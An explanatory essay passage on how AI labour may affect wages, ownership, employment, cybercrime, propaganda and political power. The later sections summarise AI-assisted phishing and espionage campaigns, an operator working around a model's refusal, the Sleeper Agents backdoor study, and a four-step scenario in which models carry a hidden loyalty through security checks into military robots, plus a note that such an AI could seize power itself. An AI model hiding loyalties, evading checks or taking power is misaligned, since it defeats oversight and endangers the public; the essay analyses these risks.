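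If land is scarce, however, that zone has to pay the rents the AI economy can afford, and the guarantee fails. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. But a tenant with no savings gets none of the rent. The guarantee also covers total wages rather than any one person's pay, so a surgeon could lose most of her income while the total went up.

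### Bottlenecks and demand for human work

Both sides of that dispute assume that machines can do everything. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, emphasises how much a few tasks that machines cannot do would limit output. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In the model above with $\sigma$ at 0.5, if machines make one kind of work unlimited and free, and that work accounts for a share $s$ of spending, output rises by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. This is the same formula as Amdahl's law for an infinite number of agents. Free software would add about 2% to output if software were 2% of spending, and free machine work in tasks that made up half of spending would only double output.

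The people who do the remaining half would become very valuable. William Baumol described a mild version of this effect in the 1960s, now known as Baumol's cost disease. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in his time, yet musicians' pay has risen many times over. Orchestras had to raise pay because musicians could otherwise have taken better-paid jobs in industries where productivity was growing.

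That mechanism works only if those other jobs still exist. If machines take over the factories and offices, those workplaces stop drawing musicians away from the orchestra, and their former workers compete for places in it. Bottlenecks raise wages only when the remaining tasks need more people with the right skills than are available. In the table of wages under automation, people doing the last 10% of tasks earn either 30 times the original wage or at most the original wage, depending on the amount of capital.

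Phil Trammell, another Stanford economist, told Epoch AI that such models are also misleading about timing, because tasks are rarely separate. He cited the example of Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to explain an argument by email and then discuss it on a video call. AI might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so she was better off writing it herself. Counting tasks suggests that automating the email would double her output, but it would have no effect until AI could also take the call. The economic effects of AI may therefore arrive later and more suddenly than such counts imply.

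People may keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists customers' wish for human contact and institutions' need for someone to hold accountable among the reasons an occupation can outlast the automation of its tasks. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

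Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if AI offered much better service. A parent with a seriously ill child would hardly refuse a better AI diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. This argument is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but less so for priests or football teams, where the human is a large part of what people want.

In the version of Hanson's model that includes such a preference, labour keeps 5% of income. If labour receives about 60% today, total wages would exceed today's once output had grown twelvefold, which takes about eight years at that version's doubling time of 27 months. Wages would keep growing with the economy, contrary to Restrepo's result, because computing could not replace this service. But much of the work would be serving the people who own the machines, and displaced skilled workers, such as lawyers, would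 not all be equally suited to it.

### Who would own the machine workers

Everyone is born owning their own labour, and nobody can legally buy other people, which limits how unequal income from work can become. There is no such limit on how many machine workers someone can own, and the income from their labour goes to their owners in proportion to how many each owns.

Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 30% of all wages and 70% of all income from capital. If labour's share of total income is 60%, they receive 46% of total income. If labour's share drops to 5%, they receive 68%, even though the ownership of capital hasn't changed. Their share would grow further if they saved a larger fraction of their income than other households.

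Workers could in principle buy the machines that replace them, but they would earn much more by buying early. While robots are scarce, one might earn back its price within months. Once manufacturers have built enough of them, competition pushes the rent down until a robot earns no more than any other investment. At a return of 5%, a $30,000 robot would bring in $1,500 a year, so an owner would need thirty, worth $900,000, to make $45,000 a year. Korinek and Suh expect returns on computing to follow the same course, staying very high during an adjustment that may last a long time and then falling to ordinary levels. People who own shares in the right companies before the change could therefore gain far more than those who buy later.

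The owner of an AI model might not collect most of the money. Developers pay for chips and data centres, and data centre owners pay for electricity and land. If several developers sell similar models, competition passes much of the gain to customers, and the lasting profits go to whoever supplies the scarcest input. Catalini and colleagues expect trust to be one such input. They predict that pay for any measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, while profits will go to firms that hold reliable data for checking results or can insure customers against mistakes.

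Several features of the technology favour concentrated ownership. Doubling a developer's chips may produce a fourfold gain, a company that owns both the model and the work gets training data from doing so, and the world relies on one chip manufacturer. A laboratory could also stop selling its best model and use it to compete with its former customers.

Open-weight models would spread the income more widely by limiting what a leading laboratory can charge for capabilities that are a year old. So would pension funds, through which many people already own small stakes in technology companies. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. Either policy would need taxes or public ownership, which people might find harder to demand if they could no longer gain bargaining power by withholding their labour.

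### What has happened to freelancers

AI is likely to affect freelance markets early, because clients can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* reports that freelance marketplaces' share of business spending in the company's data fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, firms shifted spending to AI suppliers. But the comparison starts a year before ChatGPT's release, when the pandemic had pushed remote work unusually high, so some of the fall would probably have happened without AI.

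A study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026 found smaller changes. According to UCLA Anderson Review, demand in fields exposed to AI fell by 7%. Signs of skill on a freelancer's profile became 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while price became 1.1% more predictive. This is consistent with AI making mediocre writers' work more like good writers' work, which would give clients less reason to pay more for a good writer.

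In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study with a more optimistic emphasis. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* describes demand as shifting between kinds of work, with larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same type of work and month, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

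The comparison covers only jobs that clients posted, so a client who used ChatGPT to write a product description instead of hiring someone doesn't appear in the budget figures. Average budgets could even rise because small jobs disappeared. OpenAI, which sells the AI, and Upwork, which earns fees from freelance work, also have an interest in the answer.

### What has happened to employees

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, is the best-known study to find little or no effect. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule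 out average effects of more than about 1%. This is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but agents that carry out whole assignments came later, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

American payroll data show a gap among the youngest workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which rules out mass displacement in this sample.

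Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

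The 19% compares young workers' employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it isn't the share who lost work to AI. If ten of 100 young workers who would have taken exposed jobs join 100 others in less exposed jobs instead, the totals become 90 and 110, and the measured shortfall is 18% although everyone is employed. The ADP figures resemble this example, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was only about 2% lower. Still, employment rose in every older age group, by as much as 11%, so young workers as a whole did fall behind. A would-be programmer who ends up in a less suitable job is also worse off, despite being employed.

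*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds nearly the reverse. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. Averages for whole occupations could easily miss a change confined to people under 26, which may explain the employment result. The wage result is harder to attribute to AI, because the largest falls were among low-paid service workers and top earners showed no significant effect. Low-paid Americans had unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI.

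### Separating AI from other causes

Interest rates are the main rival explanation for the gap among young workers. The US Federal Reserve raised them sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT spread, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) accepts that rates affect employment overall but argues that they are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

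The strongest evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to sort occupations by whether people mostly have AI do tasks for them or mostly use it to help them work. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. Employment also fell for young people in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that depend on practice. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

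There are also reasons for doubt, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) lists many of them. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates or that AI is replacing what they learned. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring also show a gap, but they have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

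Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, because the two groups may have differed before adoption. A company may buy AI and hire people because it is already growing. AI may also affect firms that haven't adopted it. They may stop hiring juniors because they expect to need fewer soon, or lose customers to rivals that use AI. Either would make the difference between the two groups understate AI's effect.

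Counting layoffs avoids some of these problems but relies on employers' explanations. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The true number could be lower, because executives who overhired may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. It could also be higher, because few companies want to announce that they have replaced staff with software. The count also omits young people whom companies never hired, who account for most of the change in the ADP data.

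## Crime, espionage and propaganda without skilled recruits

Criminals and spy agencies need skilled workers but have more trouble finding them than ordinary employers do, because they can't advertise openly and anyone they hire may talk to the police. This shortage protects many people who have never thought about security. AI agents could ease the shortage well before they are reliable enough to replace most employees, because an attacker who fails 49 times out of 50 may still make money.

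### Why most people never face a skilled attacker

Many internet users neglect basic precautions, yet only a small fraction come to harm each year. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explained this by the cost of labour. Scalable attacks, such as spam, cost hardly any more when the number of targets doubles, whereas targeted attacks take work for each victim. In Herley's example, a campaign of 350 million spam emails earned $2,800. Even if the campaign only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. For the same $2,800, an attacker who valued her time at the US minimum wage could spend an hour each on only 386 people.

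Someone who attacks for money will therefore make a tailored attack only if

$$P \times G > C$$

where $P$ is the chance of success, $G$ is the gain and $C$ is the cost of the labour and everything else the attack needs. A 2% chance of stealing $5,000 is worth $100. If the work costs $500, the target is safe. If it costs $5, the target is exposed, even though nothing about her own security has changed.

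Cheap labour also makes it easier to choose victims. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that attackers can't see in advance who will be profitable. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be, and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. Such a trait is hard to find. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If the cost of an attempt falls a hundredfold, one success in 2,000 attempts is enough, and the trait has to be only five times as common.

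Even with AI, the least valuable targets are not worth a tailored email. Herley cites an experiment in which personal details raised the success rate of deceptive emails from 16% to 72%. At the returns of the spam campaign, that improvement would be worth less than three thousandths of a cent per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that a language model can write a tailored email for 0.2 to 0.4 cents, around a hundred times what the improvement would be worth. AI newly exposes targets that are worth more than a fraction of a cent to an attacker but less than several hours of an expert's time. That group probably includes most individuals with savings and most small firms.

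### What recruits cost besides their wages

Recruiting people for illegal work takes months, some recruits refuse the worst tasks, and any of them can become an informer. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations, which befriend victims online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and some sketched floor plans of the compounds where gangs had held them.

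In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, largely by following scripts. The other 13% managed the operation, took the money and laundered it. If AI did all the scripted work, those 39 or so people could in principle run an operation nearly eight times as large. They would also not need a compound, which is expensive to run and which police can raid.

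Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the scripted work by having 22 volunteers exchange messages with a human operator and an AI agent for a week. The volunteers believed both were people. They complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the human operator's, and reported trusting the agent more. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few volunteers, and the experiment covered friendship and trust, not the theft of savings. Still, the agent did at least as well as a person at the work that occupies most of the staff.

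Human recruits can inform on an operation, and so can a company that rents out AI labour, because it can see what its customers' agents are doing. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers avoids that risk, but has to use a somewhat weaker model.

Commercial models also refuse some orders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a propaganda operation in which Claude refused to name real people as militants to provoke security forces into acting against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead and continued the operation. A human employee who objected might have resigned or gone to a journalist.

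### Tailored messages at four cents each

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get the recipient to open a link or give away a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared phishing messages by humans and AI on 101 volunteers from around universities, who had agreed to receive marketing emails but didn't know the purpose of the study. The share of recipients who clicked was 12% for generic messages and 54% for both human experts' messages and fully automated ones. Having a person improve the AI's messages raised the rate only to 56%.

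Researching one person and writing to them took about 34 minutes by hand. The AI did both for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues then estimated profits, assuming that 2.35% of clicks led to a theft and that the average theft brought in $136. The table gives the results per message, based on half an hour of human time without the AI and one minute with it.

| | Person, US wage | Person, Russian wage | AI, US wage | AI, Russian wage |
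|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected takings | $1.73 | $1.73 | $1.72 | $1.72 |
| Cost | $17.29 | $2.75 | $0.63 | $0.14 |
| Profit | −$15.56 | −$1.02 | +$1.09 | +$1.58 |

At either wage, an attacker loses money by tailoring each message by hand but makes a profit by using AI. Building the software would cost about $16,000, so at the Russian wage the attacker would need a little over 10,000 targets to break even.

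The comparison is less clear than it looks because the human experts wrote one message for their whole group of about 25 people. Half an hour spread over 25 recipients is 72 seconds each, about the same as the AI's minute. The AI's cost advantage therefore applies when the targets, unlike these volunteers, have little in common. Heiding and colleagues took the 2.35% figure from legitimate marketing because they lacked a credible one for crime, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) adds that a message that is cheap to generate isn't necessarily convincing.

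### Break-ins with fewer specialists

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten of these professionals and several AI systems permission to test a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, uses a supervising agent to assign work to other agents. One version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Another version, which used a different model, beat five.

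Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the system raised more false alarms than the professionals did. Nine of the best version's eleven reports were valid, and only 55% of the other version's were, while eight of the ten professionals reported nothing false. False alarms matter much less to an intruder, who can try the supposed weakness, than to a client, whose staff must investigate each one. The test spared the agents some difficulties that a real intruder would face, such as getting an account on the network, because everyone started with a student's account.

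In real operations, too, AI has let people do a much smaller share of the work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about thirty companies and government agencies and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If staff time were the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. But somebody also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

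Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of attackers. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. Criminals who breached a software company took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic judged that campaigns like these would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier, although none of the attacks relied on a wholly new method.

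People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had taken and turned it into money. Anthropic concludes that AI has lowered the cost of attacks while leaving the payoffs largely unchanged, so some targets that were not quite worth attacking before now are, as Herley's inequality predicts. The cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because they were the most notable ones Anthropic found, and it sees only the attackers who use its own models.

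AI labour can widen what an attacker can do even when it is expensive. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find a way to halve its effective key strength. That is nearly $1,700 an hour, far more than cryptographers earn, but an employer could not have hired a person at any wage to produce the result in that time. A government might consider $100,000 a low price for such a discovery, though a fraudster would struggle to recover the money. This discovery helped the defenders, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK and its designers withdrew it the next day.

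### Propaganda still needs an audience

Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran fake American social media accounts around the 2016 US election. According to a US indictment of February 2018, it employed hundreds of people, including more than 80 on its American project by July 2016. The wider campaign had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million. It was hard to keep so many employees from talking. In 2015 the activist Lyudmila Savchuk took a job at the agency and then told journalists what she had seen.

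AI can now do most of the writing for a propaganda operation. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one account belonging to a French advertising agency, LKM Company. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which would take one writer about eight years at three articles a day. Few real readers responded, though Anthropic cut off the operation before it had much time to build an audience.

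Propaganda operations reached more people when they had an established outlet. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking organiser used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that broadcast it daily. Across the nine cases in its report, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. Writing was evidently not what limited these operations, since an unknown website would remain unknown even if it published a hundred times as many articles.

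The Russian and Iranian influence operations that OpenAI reported had mixed results and still used people. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a front research centre in Latin America, where the local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The group used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of its claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. In both operations, AI reduced the need for writers, but the operators relied on real staff or real publications for credibility.

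### Steps that still need people

The bottleneck in crime for profit is getting the money out. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits how much money thieves can make from stolen passwords. If AI agents stole ten times as many passwords, they would mostly lower the price of stolen passwords.

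Cryptocurrency has weakened this limit. Gressel and colleagues report that, over four years, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams. The limit doesn't apply to a spy agency that steals information, because it wants the documents themselves.

AI agents can also hire people for physical tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job postings on RentAHuman, a website launched for this purpose in February 2026. About a third of the postings came through channels meant for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Workers saw only a description of their own task, so someone who photographed a building or collected a parcel would have little to tell the police about the plan behind it. Some postings were for help with fraud or impersonation.

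The market was still very small. Only 37 postings were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no recorded worker. A person could also have been behind any posting made through a software channel. Even so, the website removes much of the delay and risk of recruiting through criminal contacts, and a single operator could use it to find people in dozens of countries.

### Whether defenders gain as much

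Agents that can find software flaws for intruders can also find them for the software's owner and help repair them. A supplier writes each repair once for all users, so the cost per user is low. Anthropic cites such defensive uses as a reason to release capable models despite their misuse, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence from the 2025 espionage campaign.

Defenders can also have the best models first. In the eight months its September report covers, Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which involved copying a model's abilities. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. If open-weight models stay about nine months behind the best models, software makers have that long to find and fix the flaws the next open-weight model will be able to exploit.

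Large companies and governments can pay for far more computing than most criminals can, but some criminals steal it. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Other groups switched to their victims' AI accounts as soon as they had broken in. An intruder who hijacked a company's own AI agents would control a workforce that was already operating inside the company's systems.

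An imperfect defence can still make an attack unprofitable. In the example of a 2% chance at $5,000, an attack that costs $5 loses money once its chance of success falls below 0.1%. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for suspicious emails, it caught 97.25% of 363 phishing messages. A filter that good would cut the 2% to 0.055%, making the attack worth only $2.75. The model raised no false alarms, but the sample included just 18 legitimate emails, so it could still block an unacceptable share of ordinary mail. An attack that cost five cents instead of $5 would also remain profitable despite the filter.

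Defenders can also waste attackers' time. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes AI agents that pose as gullible people and keep scammers talking, at a language model cost of just over $2 a day. If half the people who answer a scammer are actually these agents, finding each real victim takes twice as much work. The extra work does much more harm to a scammer who employs people than to one who uses AI. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) predicts an arms race in which scammers' agents learn to screen out the impostors.

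Finding flaws only helps if somebody repairs them, and many organisations are slow to do so. The university in the ARTEMIS test scanned its machines every month and set deadlines for repairs, but the ten professionals still found 49 valid flaws, and each professional found at least one critical flaw. A monthly schedule is also too slow for attacks like one in Anthropic's September report, in which criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

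Partial repairs may also help less than one would expect. Suppose an intruder has a one-in-five chance of finding any particular flaw. With 49 flaws, the intruder is almost certain to find at least one. If the owner fixes 44 of them, the intruder still has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the remaining five. Real flaws differ in severity, so fixing the worst first would help more than this calculation suggests.

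Heiding and colleagues argue that language models raise attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. That seems too pessimistic for a large bank or a major software company, which can run agents continuously and install security fixes quickly. The argument is more convincing for a charity, a small clinic or a retired person, who may have nobody to install a fix or question a suspicious message. They are also the kind of target that becomes worth attacking when labour is cheap. They would benefit most from protection that phone makers, email services and banks provide by default, because they wouldn't have to buy or manage it.

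### Losses so far

The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) puts total reported losses at $20.877 billion, from more than a million complaints. Of those, 22,364 complaints (about 2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (about 4%) of the losses. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams caused $8.6 billion of the total losses and $632 million of the AI-related losses.

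The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. AI may help criminals steal larger sums, or investment scams, which cause large losses, may just make up a larger share of the AI-related cases. The $893 million figure is almost certainly too low, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them.

Total losses don't yet show an obvious break in the trend. The FBI reported losses of $12.5 billion for 2023 and $16.6 billion for 2024, so reported losses grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. If cheap AI labour had removed the main limit on fraud, growth should have accelerated. The limits on getting money out may have held growth back, or criminals may have used AI mainly to cut their own costs, which would not change victims' losses.

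Most fraud also goes unreported. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives an estimate about seven times the FBI's total. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, gives $15.9 billion in reported scams and estimates of more than $500 billion a year. If victims reported 12% of their losses one year and 14% the next, the official total would rise by 17% with no change in crime. The 2025 figures also exclude most of the operations in Anthropic's September report, because those operations took place in 2026.

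## Political and military power without human cooperation

A government needs the cooperation of millions of people. Soldiers and police carry out its orders, officials run its offices, and workers produce what it taxes. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant would fall if enough of his subjects stopped serving him. The political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler with enough machines to do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers would need far fewer people to cooperate.

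Germany's Kapp Putsch shows how much even an armed ruler can depend on officials and workers. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the government. Many civil servants wouldn't work for him, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up within five days, although hardly anyone had fought his soldiers. But refusing orders doesn't always protect an elected government. It had helped Kapp at the start, when army commanders would not order their men to fire on the rebels.

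### When soldiers refuse

Several governments have fallen soon after their own forces stopped obeying. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the crowds they had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. In the Philippines in 1986, marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive through the civilians protecting a group of rebel officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled. In Moscow in 1991, a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

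Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones, and did much better when members of the security forces defected. Part of this correlation may arise because soldiers are more likely to desert a government they already expect to lose. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful, with Chenoweth reporting in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded.

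Even a senior officer's refusal can fail to stop a crackdown. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead China's 38th Group Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, a court sentenced him to five years in prison, and troops under other commanders cleared the streets, killing at least hundreds of people. In Bahrain in 2011, the government put down mass protests with police, some of whom it had recruited abroad, and Saudi troops supported them.

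Suppose a crackdown takes ten army units, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. A ruler with exactly ten units has only an 11% chance that all of them will obey, while a ruler with twenty has a better than 99.9% chance that at least ten will. Refusal therefore restrains rulers mainly when they need nearly every unit, or when one unit's refusal encourages others. Robots would weaken this restraint in both cases, because they would serve as spare units and wouldn't be influenced by other units' refusal, so a ruler could escape it long before machines could replace every soldier.

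### Why elites accepted democracy

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) makes a similar argument from history. Nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since the first ones appeared. Democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred years, and social trends of that length often reverse.

Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracy spread when it did. In their theory, elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from a revolt. Industrialisation brought both changes. A government can easily divide a landowner's estate among farmers, but breaking up a car factory destroys much of its value, so industrialists had less reason to expect voters to try it. They also benefited from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Crowded cities and mass armies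 also made it more dangerous to deny ordinary people the vote.

Automation could reverse these changes. If most people lived on welfare while a few lived on investments, voters would have more reason to demand redistribution, and educating them would no longer benefit the owners. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing, and machines might also suppress protests. Garfinkel would bet on democracy declining over the coming centuries, but doesn't think anyone can predict it with confidence. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) likewise argues that modern democracy depends on unusual conditions that may not last. The theory explains why elites first gave people the vote better than it predicts whether they could take it back. Citizens of an established democracy would still have votes, courts and newspapers to defend themselves while their labour lost its value.

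### Coups that need few supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power by a small group or even one person. Davidson discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview that begins with how people stage coups without AI. The paper describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. The leaders of an AI laboratory could also build systems with a secret loyalty, which might work as follows:

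1. They train a model to serve them while behaving normally in every test.
2. That model helps to build its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
3. The armed forces buy robots that run on these models, because the robots pass the security checks.
4. Once enough robots are in service, they obey the plotters instead of the government.

There is some evidence that developers can train a hidden behaviour into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is a long way from a model that hides a political loyalty through years of use and passes it on.

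The plotters would also have to trust their machines. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the plotters couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control during the coup. If the AI had aims of its own, their coup would make it easy for the AI to take power instead.

### States that no longer need taxpayers

A ruler might neglect the public even without planning to seize power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A state funded by income tax gains from building schools, because educated citizens pay more tax. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have no financial reason to build schools.

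Drago and Laine compare this with states that depend on oil income, which often do little for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and armed drones to remove that threat, so they think most autocracies with labour-replacing AI would treat their citizens as Equatorial Guinea has.

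They also suggest that a warning sign of this would be a state coming to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, whereas taxes on all companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's in 2022.

Researchers disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship, which weakens the comparison with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over time and found that growing reliance on resources didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine treat Norway as proof that good institutions can overcome the resource curse,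 but doubt that many countries could build such institutions in time.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. Institutions now serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour to run. This need for labour gives people influence even when they don't deliberately use it. An army drawn from the population, for instance, limits how badly a government can treat that population.

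Governments would have strong reasons to replace human officials and soldiers with AI systems and robots. AI officials would work faster, cost less, and wouldn't take bribes or build up their own power. A country that kept human officials and soldiers might also fall behind its rivals. But each replacement would remove someone who might have questioned an order. Politicians would also come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean, so elections could continue but have less and less influence on how the country is governed.

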